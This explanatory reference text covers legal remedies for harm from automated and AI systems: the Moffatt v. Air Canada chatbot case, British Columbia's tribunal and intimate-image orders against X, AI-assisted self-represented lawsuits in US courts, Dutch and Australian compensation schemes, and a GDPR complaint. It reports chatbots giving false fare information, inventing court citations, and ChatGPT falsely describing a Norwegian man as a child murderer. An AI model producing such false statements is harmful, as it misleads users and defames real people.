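Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel.

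Moffatt booked the flight and, five days later, booked a return flight. An agent had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, roughly half the normal price. Moffatt applied for a refund of the difference on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for much of the next three months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would look at updating it, but did not offer the refund. Moffatt then claimed C$880 at the tribunal.

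Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had not named a legal theory, so Rivers did what a claimant's lawyer would normally do and worked out that the complaint amounted to negligent misrepresentation. That means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

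The airline lost two further points by failing to produce documents. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, and it denied the C$380 fare without giving another figure. Rivers inferred that Air Canada had no better evidence on the fare. American courts can draw a similar inference when a defendant like K.G. stays silent, but here the inference counted against the party that held all the records. The tribunal did not have to examine how the chatbot worked because a screenshot of its answer was enough, whereas Derek Mobley needs years of Workday's ratings.

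Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for the tribunal's fees, and gave Air Canada 14 days to pay. The fares and taxes he listed add up to a loss of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20, too little to be worth the time an appeal would take.

The low fee made the case worth bringing. Suppose Moffatt had a 60% chance of winning. The claim would bring in 0.6 × C$650.88, or about C$391 on average. A 40% chance of losing the C$125 fee would cost C$50 on average, leaving about C$341. With a lawyer charging C$1,500, Moffatt would lose about C$1,160 on average, because the tribunal rarely makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

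The order still came 15 months after the chatbot gave Moffatt its answer. Tribunal decisions do not bind other courts, so another passenger misled by a chatbot would have to bring a separate claim, though that claim could be short and cite this decision.

### The steps and how long they take

The tribunal takes small claims of up to C$5,000. A claimant starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire that explains the relevant law and offers template letters. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and about a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many of the other users resolved their problem on their own. Some surely did, but others may have given up, and the tribunal can't tell them apart because the questionnaire is anonymous.

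Someone who goes ahead files an application and pays a fee, which is C$25 lower online. People on low incomes can ask the tribunal to waive it, usually without sending documents. The other side then receives a notice and must respond by a deadline. If the other side doesn't respond, the tribunal generally assumes they are liable. Default and non-compliance decisions ended 22% of the small claims closed that year. The tribunal's rules on delivering notices are looser than a court's, which helps claimants but sometimes means the other side never hears about the case. The tribunal granted 73 of 83 requests to cancel default and non-compliance decisions across all types of dispute.

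If both sides take part, they first negotiate on a confidential online platform. A case manager then tries to help them agree. If they do, the tribunal can turn the agreement into an enforceable order and usually refunds the fees. Agreements and withdrawals together ended 47% of small claims. The tribunal does not report them separately, and a claimant may withdraw after being paid or after losing patience.

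When the parties can't agree, the claimant usually pays a second fee and a tribunal member makes a binding decision, as Rivers did in the Air Canada case. That happened in 23% of small claims. The winner can file the order with the Provincial Court, where it has the same force as that court's own orders. Collecting from Air Canada is easy, but a winner whose former landlord has moved away has to find the landlord's assets, like anyone with a court judgment. The tribunal's outcome figures don't show whether winners were paid.

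The process has become slower as more people use it. The tribunal received 8,806 claims of all kinds that year, 66% more than three years earlier, and had 8,044 open at the end of it. The average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 208 the next year and 277 in 2024/25. The tribunal's chair, Shelley Lopez, attributes this to rising volumes and limited government funding. She reports that participants remain satisfied apart from the delays, but only 487 people responded to about 11,000 survey invitations. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026), from June, had 41 responses and describes the delays as a continuing problem.

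A court ruling may bring the tribunal more claims. In August 2026 the province's Court of Appeal held that airline passengers can bring contractual claims for standard flight-disruption compensation to the tribunal and can assign them to third parties (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). A company could therefore collect hundreds of passengers' claims and pursue them for a share of the money. That would help people who would never fill in a questionnaire themselves, but would also lengthen the queue.

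### Orders over intimate images

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act took effect on 29 January 2024. It covers pictures of a person who is nude, nearly nude or engaged in sexual activity, even if a stranger could not recognise the person (Lee, 2026, *Sharing Someone’s Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000*). It also covers images altered in any way, which the province takes to include deepfakes. Because "nearly nude" is enough, a complaint about a bikini picture like the one Grok made of the South Carolina woman would have a better chance under this Act than under the American removal law.

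A victim can ask for three things:

- A protection order can require whoever shared the image to destroy every copy, platforms to remove it and search engines to stop listing it.
- Damages compensate the victim.
- An administrative penalty punishes someone who ignores a protection order, and the money goes to the provincial government.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal can decide a request for protection orders separately from a claim for money, so it can order an image removed before it settles what the victim has lost. In *AQ v. BW* (2025), a woman without a lawyer claimed C$5,000, then the maximum, for an image that a man had allegedly shared. The tribunal dealt with her request for protection orders in another decision.

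Maximum damages rose to C$75,000 on 18 March 2026. Lee reports that a man in Kamloops then had to pay a former partner C$50,000. He had sent her pictures privately to other users of an internet forum, and at least twelve later circulated online. One post drew more than 30,000 views. On 4 December, iNFOnews.ca's *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (2026) reported an award of the full C$75,000.

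The tribunal skips negotiation because most victims would have little reason to negotiate with the person who shared the pictures. A case manager helps the victim assemble evidence, and a tribunal member then decides. Applying for a protection order or a penalty is free. The annual report's figures for the year to March 2025 allow a comparison with small claims.

| | Small claims | Intimate images |
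|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 5,737 | 222 |
| Claims closed | 4,715 | 148 |
| Average days to close | 250 | 58 |
| Median days to close | 198 | 42 |
| Agreed or withdrawn | 47% | 29% |
| Default or non-compliance | 22% | 1% |
| Final decision | 23% | 69% |

The tribunal's average of 58 days is far longer than the 48 hours American platforms now have to answer a removal notice. But the tribunal looks at the evidence before making an order, and the order can bind the person who shared the image as well as the platform. Victims also get more privacy than the women suing xAI, who had to persuade a judge to let them use pseudonyms. The Act requires a ban on publishing the victim's name, and the tribunal does not normally publish protection orders.

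The tribunal says it has not yet seen significant numbers of these claims, especially from minors. The 222 claims probably came from fewer than 222 people, since one victim may file separately for an order, damages and a penalty. The tribunal does not say how many involved AI. People used the questionnaire for intimate images 1,115 times, about five times the number of claims. The process is free and hides the victim's name, which removes much of the cost and exposure described at the start of this reference. The likely reasons for the low numbers are therefore that many victims have not heard of it, can't face describing the images to anyone, or don't know who made them.

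### X and the picture it blocked only in Canada

In March 2025, Eric Regehr, the tribunal's vice-chair, ordered the removal of an intimate image of a transgender woman from British Columbia, whom the tribunal calls TR. CP24 (2025) reported that someone had altered the picture to put her head on a masculine body. X blocked the image throughout Canada, because it cannot block by province, but left it visible everywhere else.

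One account kept reposting the picture, and X blocked each new post when TR reported it. TR, who had no lawyer, applied for a penalty on 8 April 2025. She had trouble serving X, which did not have to accept the papers through its online portal, so X did not respond until 16 July.

X argued that a provincial law could not reach beyond British Columbia. Regehr rejected this in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025), issued on 4 September. He had no power to rule on constitutional arguments, so he had to presume that the Act was valid, and the order had plainly told X to remove the image. He thought blocking it in Canada was "really not a solution at all", because TR knew that most of the world could still see it and that Canadians could get round the block with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. The maximum penalty for a company is C$5,000 a day, up to C$100,000 per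 order. X had not complied for about three months, and Regehr imposed the full C$100,000.

TR got none of that money. She had asked for compensation for her time, which the tribunal awards only in extraordinary circumstances. Regehr refused, partly because TR had used AI to draft her reply, which quoted paragraph 150 of a decision that has only 124 paragraphs.

X asked the province's Supreme Court to review the decision. According to iNFOnews.ca, X said it had "promptly complied" by blocking the image in Canada, and the province's attorney general, Nikki Sharma, said she was "deeply disturbed" by the challenge. CANTECH Law (2025), a Canadian technology-law association, noted the application in December 2025. No ruling on the application had been published by early November 2026.

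Meanwhile the picture stayed up outside Canada, and TR applied for a second C$100,000 penalty. This time X sent much more evidence, including an expert's affidavit that the image would be legal in the United States and that American courts had refused to enforce Canadian orders about online content. Regehr dismissed the application on 2 November 2026 (Steacy, 2026, *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*). He found that X had still not met the strict terms of the order but had made "every reasonable effort" to comply. He relied on comity, the principle that courts should avoid reading a law in a way that intrudes on other countries' sovereignty.

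The Canadian Press, in paNOW's *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined for not deleting intimate image* (2026), described this as reversing the first fine. Steacy reported instead that Regehr refused a further penalty while the first one remained before the court. Steacy's account is more likely, because the application Regehr dismissed was for a new penalty.

X then asked for TR to pay its legal fees of roughly US$119,000, more than the penalty it had avoided. Regehr refused, partly because such orders could have a "chilling effect" on individuals who take on huge companies. If he had agreed, anyone using the free procedure to challenge a platform would have risked having to pay the platform's legal fees.

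The case shows that a local tribunal can provide a limited remedy. People around TR can no longer see the picture on X without going to some trouble. X blocked posts promptly because it operates in Canada and has reason to obey the law there, while ClothOff's operators have not done as much for anyone. But TR has to keep finding and reporting new posts, and the tribunal can't make X delete them, as X does with posts that break its own rules.

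The same person decided both penalty cases, and X's conduct was essentially the same in each. The main difference was that X argued its case properly the second time. A simple procedure let Moffatt beat Air Canada, which had sent an employee and submitted few documents. The same procedure protected TR less once X brought an expert on American law, because she had nobody to answer him. The tribunal could reduce that disadvantage by appointing a lawyer to argue the other side when a platform raises questions of international law. The Supreme Court's ruling on the first penalty matters more, because it will bind the tribunal.

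### Self-represented claimants in US federal courts

Most courts expect far more of a claimant than the tribunal does. To sue in a US federal court, a person has to explain why the court has jurisdiction, choose a legal theory and allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. The filing fee is $405. For two decades, about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases in those courts involved someone without a lawyer.

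In their preprint *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million cases going back to 2005. They found that self-represented cases made up 16.8% of the total in the year to September 2025. These cases had averaged about 23,000 a year before the 2023 fiscal year and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers barely changed. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing claims rather than defending them.

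Three of Shah and Levy's findings suggest that chatbots are a cause. The increase was concentrated in types of case where people had often managed without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly appeared in complex ones such as patent disputes. It also occurred in almost every state, so changes in local court rules probably don't explain it. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and probably contained too few by self-represented people.

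Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that none of this proves AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. Shah and Levy concede this and say only that the trend is hard to explain without AI.

The comparison of old and new cases includes only those with at least 180 days of follow-up and counts only outcomes within that time, because otherwise recent years would contain only the quickest cases. Since chatbots spread, judges have dismissed about 63% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, up from 60%. Another 23% settled, up from 20%, and 13% were clear losses. Under 1% were clear wins, as before, though few cases of any kind reach a judgment on the merits within six months.

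The percentages are discouraging, but the number of cases has roughly doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. There were between two and three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Some people who would once have got nothing now get something, but the data do not include settlement amounts, and a settlement may be worth less than the filing fee.

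Courts also have more to read. Filings, orders and other docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Because there were also more cases, the total for each court was up 158% by mid-2025. Entries in cases with lawyers rose too, from 18.2 to 22.5, so claimants using chatbots are not the only reason for the increase. So far, cases have not taken longer to finish.

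*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints that seemed to be AI-written. It linked 12,842 self-represented complaints to court records and scored each one on features of its text, using complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold for flagging. Among those filed since, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged complaints cited more law, more often came from first-time filers, and did not win more often. Chatbots may not have caused the higher dismissal rate. People whose cases several lawyers had declined may be the most likely to use a chatbot, and their claims would probably have failed anyway.

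### Does AI help ease the burden?

Many of these people have no realistic alternative. *Justice by Chatbot?* (The Law Reporters, 2026) cites a 2022 Legal Services Corporation estimate that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems. The article, based on a Reuters report, describes Nicole Silverberg of Las Vegas, who couldn't find a lawyer who would sue her former landlord in return for a share of any winnings. ChatGPT and Grok helped her file motions and find weaknesses in the other side's arguments. They also cited cases that did not exist, and a judge warned her that she might be penalised. Her suit was still going in May 2026, after a long effort to serve the defendants.

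Her experience fits the federal data. A chatbot reduces the work of writing, but it cannot deliver papers to a defendant who avoids them or obtain records that a company refuses to hand over. It can also make the claimant's position worse. Jeffrey Cohen, who supervises students helping self-represented people at Boston College Law School, told Reuters that chatbots tend to encourage users to sue without properly checking limitation periods or gaps in the evidence. US judges have reprimanded lawyers and self-represented people nearly 1,000 times over improper use of AI. Invented cases also create work for judges and opposing lawyers, who have to look up each one.

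Sonja Ebron, who runs Courtroom5, an AI service for self-represented people, argues that better documents are getting more claims past the early stages. The two studies give little support for this in general, since dismissal rates have not fallen. It may be true of services that check citations and deadlines, but neither study examined those services separately.

AI advice seems most useful before a claimant files. A chatbot that tells a misled passenger to save the screenshot, explains that a free or cheap forum exists and warns that the limitation period is about to expire would remove several obstacles to filing. It needs to be right about a few facts, which the user can check on the forum's website. A ten-page argument full of citations is much harder for a non-lawyer to check, as TR discovered. How much a chatbot can help therefore depends partly on the forum's design. Moffatt needed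 a screenshot, some emails and a sum, and Rivers identified the law that applied.

However, a simpler forum attracts more claims, and someone has to decide them. Congress sets the number of US federal judges, which has hardly grown since 1990. British Columbia can add tribunal staff whenever it is willing to pay for them, but waits there nearly doubled in two years. The tribunal's figures don't link the increase to AI. If chatbots bring in many more claimants, small claims that now take eight months will take longer unless the province spends more.

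## Compensation for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt

British Columbia's tribunal can only help people who file a claim. A government that has wronged people through its own systems should find it easier to help them, because it already has their names and records of what it took. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefit. Australia's welfare department used a calculation that became known as Robodebt to demand money that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe. But neither country had finished compensating them by December 2026.

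### How the Dutch authority accused parents

Dutch parents get childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk model to choose some of the applications it checked. The software used past cases to score applications on how likely they were to contain errors. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why they had scored highly. Other parents came under suspicion without the model, for example because investigators distrusted their childcare agency.

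Officials, with the courts' support, cancelled a whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her own share in full. A parent who had received €15,000 might have to repay all of it over a missing receipt for €300. Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, a couple from Nijverdal, had to repay tens of thousands of euros and fell deep into debt, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

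### Three stages of compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. A new office, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), handles the claims in up to three stages:

1. In the first test, staff quickly check whether a parent seems to be a victim. Those who pass receive €30,000.
2. In the full assessment, a case officer goes through each year of benefit, listens to the parent's account and applies a formula.
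3. A parent whose loss was greater than the formula covers, perhaps because she lost her house, can then claim for her actual loss.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report from the finance ministry, sets out the formula. The parent gets back the lost benefit, plus 25% of that amount for financial harm and €500 for every six months between the first bad news and the decision. If the tax authority took €8,000 from a mother in 2012 and UHT decided her case in 2024, the formula would give her €8,000 + €2,000 + €12,000 = €22,000 before interest, so UHT would raise the payment to €30,000.

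By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied. UHT had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301. The average award was €40,418, but about 60% of recognised parents received only the €30,000 minimum. Those who had already received it after the first test got an explanation and an apology from the full assessment, but no more money.

The full assessment mattered most to people whom the first test had wrongly turned down. Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister responsible for the scheme, told parliament in March 2026 that there were 14,805 such people (Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026)). That is about a third of all recognised victims. Stopping after the first test would have made UHT much faster but left those parents with nothing.

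### Why the full assessments took five years

UHT had to assess everyone who applied, including roughly 25,000 people who did not qualify as victims under its rules. People with doubtful cases had good reason to apply because they could receive €30,000. Staff had to collect records from several systems, and a parent's file could exceed a thousand pages. By December 2021, 49,491 parents had applied and UHT had completed 5,333 of their cases. Two years later, it had completed about half.

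Whenever a case officer proposed to reject a claim for one or more years, an independent committee reviewed the proposal. The committee completed 34,510 reviews, and in 2025 it disagreed with UHT in just over 3% of cases. It worked quickly, but each review added a step that rarely changed the result.

When UHT missed its legal deadline, a parent could ask a judge to set a new one, with a financial penalty for further delay. Judges did this 17,937 times by the end of 2025, and UHT missed the new deadline in 14,083 cases, or 79%. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen then acknowledged that the system had not been able to handle so many people in time. Penalties can speed up an office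 that is delaying by choice, but they don't provide more trained case officers, and the state was paying them out of public money.

Parents filed 19,903 objections to decisions under the various parts of the scheme, of which 8,703 were still open at the end of 2025. An advisory committee took an average of 21 weeks to give its opinion, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, with one six-week extension. UHT fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections it decided.

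Parents could claim for actual loss only at the end of this queue, after the full assessment. A committee then examined the individual losses. Palmen wrote in July 2026 that clearing the remaining claims this way would have taken at least another 10 to 20 years.

Ordinary courts were not quick either. A court in Almelo ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards the Nijverdal family, but three years later they were still trying to recover their actual loss. In September 2026 an independent examination found that the scandal had caused psychological harm to the parents and their children. Their lawyer said nobody had established that link in a civil case before.

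### The move to settlements

In January 2025 an advisory committee led by Van Dam recommended two simpler routes to compensation for actual loss, according to a ministerial letter on 1848.nl, a site that republishes parliamentary papers. In one, SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, listens to a parent's story and works out a sum from it. In the other, parents use a government website, MijnHerstel, to indicate which harms they think they can claim for. Both routes use the same list of standard amounts and aim for a settlement agreement instead of a formal decision.

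Parents who use MijnHerstel can expect an offer after about a month, while SGH takes three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Still, four in five parents choose SGH. Many probably do not want to deal with the government again, or want someone to hear what happened to them. Palmen had hoped more parents would choose MijnHerstel.

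As a result, the queue has moved to SGH. By September 2026 it was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026), a member of parliament, cited the newspaper Trouw for a wait of 180 days before SGH took up a claim. More than 20,000 parents had applied for compensation for their actual losses by June, and the ministry expected about 26,000. Only about 75 parents signed a settlement through MijnHerstel in its first six months. Since September, UHT has generally sent parents to MijnHerstel if they do not choose a route themselves.

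Since summer 2026, parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts have been able to ask for an individual calculation. They have to show that the benefit problems caused their loss and how large it was. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but is expected to miss that date, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

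The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Only about a quarter of that, €1.7 billion, went to parents through the first test and full assessment, the payments most people associate with the scheme. The remaining €5.2 billion includes staff costs and penalties, but also money to pay off families' debts, compensate children and fund help from local councils.

### Parents who may not have been victims

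In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that UHT had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If NRC is right, nearly half the recognised parents should not have qualified, and the state paid them at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the investigation, which relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians ignored repeated warnings, which delayed help for people the state really had wronged.

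Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. Much of the dispute is about whether the tax authority sent letters before it stopped a parent's benefit. Palmen argued that postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether the parent replied. UHT would have to repeat every full assessment to find out, and she refused to do that.

Her refusal is reasonable because the state has already falsely accused these people once, but it also means that nobody will ever know how accurate the scheme was. The full assessment was supposed to be worth the extra time because it was more reliable than a quick test. It was clearly better at finding victims whom the test had missed, but there is no comparable evidence that it was good at excluding people who were not victims.

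### Children and parents abroad

The compensation scheme began with the parent who had applied for the benefit, although the debts hurt whole families. Officials took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). The government plans to apologise to them in January 2027 and to start by reviewing a limited number of their files. Children can receive payments under a separate part of the scheme, and on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague also held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. Three members of parliament have asked Palmen about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

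A separate team supports about 1,700 parents abroad, in 45 countries. Dutch law can pause debt collection in the Netherlands, but not collection by a bank in Turkey. A foreign government may also count the compensation as wealth and stop a parent's welfare payments. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that would give parents abroad the same conditions and deadlines for practical support as parents in the Netherlands (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The bill would not solve the problems with foreign creditors and tax offices.

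### How Robodebt worked

Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on it. From July 2015 the welfare department's Robodebt system, which did not use machine learning, took people's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a longer period. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treated her as having failed to report A$1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed.

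She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. If she couldn't, the department could take the money from her benefits, tax refund or bank account. The government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

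Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected debts calculated this way, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal generally did not publish these decisions, so a person with a new debt was unlikely to learn that others had won.

### The test case and the refunds

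Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court. Its first claimant, Madeleine Masterton, never got a ruling because the department recalculated her debt as zero. The second, Deanna Amato, had lost a tax refund of about A$1,700. The department dropped her debt too and returned the money, but her lawyers continued the case over interest on the refund. On 27 November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and the court declared it so.

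Few private lawyers would take a case over A$1,700, let alone the interest on it. The department could have kept ending cases by cancelling one debt at a time, as it did with Masterton's. A funded legal service could afford to bring another case for a new claimant.

Six months after the ruling, the government announced it would refund everyone, and it began paying in July 2020. People did not have to prove anything, because the department's records showed which debts relied on averaging and how much it had collected. This was the fastest and most accurate remedy in either country. But the refunds only returned people's money, sometimes years late, and did not compensate those who had gone without food to pay.

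A group claim, filed a week before the Amato ruling, also sought compensation. The two sides settled in November 2020, and a judge approved the deal in June 2021. The people who had paid shared about A$112 million in 2022, an average of less than A$300 each.

### The royal commission and the second settlement

In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to hand over documents. Its July 2023 report led to the release of thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not obtained during the group claim. The documents supported a much more serious allegation, that officials had committed misfeasance in public office by harming people through Robodebt when they knew it was unlawful or did not care whether it was.

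Two members of the original group, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked in September 2024 for permission to appeal against the first settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. The judge, Jonathan Beach, approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, calling Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". A company that helped fund the appeal receives A$35 million from the compensation.

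People in the group can choose one of two ways to be paid:

- A fixed payment is A$1,750 for people from whom the department collected more than they owed, and they need no evidence. It is A$1,000 for people who had paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, if they show that the demand caused them a loss.
- An individual assessment covers proven financial loss, up to A$20,000 for distress linked to that loss or to physical harm, and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Further damages for especially bad treatment have no cap.

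The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. They have to use the individual assessment.

In October 2026 Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the payment agency's page for claimants, gave October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Some may therefore have gone out by early December, but neither the agency nor the administrator appears to have confirmed any. Individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, and the evidence before Beach suggested they would finish by the end of July that year.

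The court extended the registration deadline from 6 March to 15 May 2026. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29% of the 433,000 people who received unlawful demands. Registration was free, and the government sent notices by post, email, text message or its online portal. But many recipients may have ignored the notices because they had learned to dread official messages about Robodebt.

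The government could have sent the A$1,750 payment that required no evidence automatically, because it already knew who qualified. If all 381,000 people who had paid qualified, this would have cost about A$667 million, so the payment would have had to be smaller or the fund larger. Leftover money goes back to the government, whereas Anthropic does not get back what authors fail to claim.

### Legal aid and the courts

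In *Why Effective AI Governance Depends on Strong Justice Systems*, Edwards (2026) argues, like Pi and Proctor, that rules on AI often neglect what happens after someone is harmed. He draws on the report *A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance* and on cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States. He wants governments to involve courts and legal aid organisations in designing those rules, and notes that justice systems already struggle to give people equal access.

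Amato's case is good evidence for legal aid, since her lawyers obtained in months what hundreds of thousands of people could not get by arguing with the department individually. The Netherlands gives recognised parents free legal help, including those living abroad. However, Dutch experience shows that access to a judge is not enough. The Council of State upheld the tax authority's harsh approach until October 2019 and later apologised. When judges did side with parents and ordered UHT to decide faster, it mostly failed to comply.

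Legal aid and courts therefore seem best at establishing early that a system is unlawful. Paying the victims requires an office with the staff and records to do it. Governments that take Edwards's advice would have to fund both.

### Standard payments or individual assessment?

The Netherlands and Australia combined the two methods differently.

| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First money | €30,000, from 2021 | Refunds, from July 2020 |
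| Later compensation | Average of €40,418 in total after the full assessment, plus any actual loss | Under A$300 on average in 2022, then A$1,000, A$1,750 or an individual sum |
| What victims must do | Apply, give an account, and claim separately for actual loss | Nothing for the refund; register for the second settlement |
| Known or alleged errors | First test missed 14,805 victims; NRC says UHT wrongly recognised 20,000 parents | Two-thirds or more of those affected are outside the second settlement |
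| Expected end | End of 2027, probably later | July 2028 |

The Australian refunds were faster mainly because officials had made the same mistake in every case, and it was visible in the records. Dutch officials had wronged parents in different ways. UHT looked for five signs of bias, such as stopping a benefit without considering the individual case or rejecting a claim over a trivial irregularity. A computer could not have found these signs in a list of debts, so some individual checking was unavoidable.

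Standard payments reach people while they still need the money, cost little to administer and spare victims from proving their suffering to the government that caused it. The size of the payment also matters. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 was generous and gave families immediate relief, but it gave people more reason to dispute who counted as a victim. Fewer people would make a doubtful claim or file an objection for €1,750.

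A standard payment is badly suited to someone who lost a home, a career or the care of a child. A$1,750 would not cover a month's rent in much of Sydney. Individual assessment can also lead officials to admit exactly what they did wrong. Some victims value this as much as the money, and the popularity of SGH suggests that many do.

The evidence supports paying compensation in stages. Officials should first return whatever their records show they took, without waiting for claims. They should then offer a modest standard payment and individually assess only people who say they lost much more. The Dutch scheme instead put nearly everyone through a full assessment. Many who had already received €30,000 got no more money from it, and people with the greatest losses had to wait behind them.

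Australia's second settlement separates the two groups better, but it makes each person choose between a quick A$1,750 and an assessment that may not lead to a payment until 2028. Someone with a serious illness and no savings may have to take the A$1,750. Dutch parents could keep their €30,000 while they waited for a larger award, and Australia could also have treated its fixed payment as an advance.

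## Europe's complaint and liability rules for AI errors

Dutch and Australian officials had the names of the people they had wronged, but nobody keeps such a list when a chatbot invents something about a person, who may learn of it only by chance. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed for him. The answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, but he has never been accused of a crime.

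Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), he says he is most afraid that someone could read the answer he complained about and believe it.

### What Holmen asked for

On 20 March 2025 noyb took Holmen's case to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway is outside the EU but applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The complaint asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer and adjust its model, and to restrict OpenAI's use of his data in the meantime. It also suggests a fine, but does not ask for compensation because data protection authorities cannot award any.

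OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb agrees that ChatGPT has stopped repeating the story, since it now searches the web when asked about a person. But noyb argues that the false data may remain in the model, and that only retraining the whole model would remove all doubt. In response to an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had said it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

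It is unclear what OpenAI would have to delete, because ChatGPT produces likely sequences of words and may have made up the murders without any record of them in the model. If so, an order to block the claim would give Holmen most of what he can realistically get. A regulator is unlikely to order a company to retrain a model over one man's case, but it could require a better process than a template reply.

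### Why a Norwegian complaint went to Ireland

Under the "one-stop shop", the GDPR gives each company that operates across Europe one main regulator. People can complain to the authority in their own country. If the company has its main European establishment in another country, the local authority passes the complaint to the authority there. That authority leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, decides. Ireland's authority leads investigations of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin.

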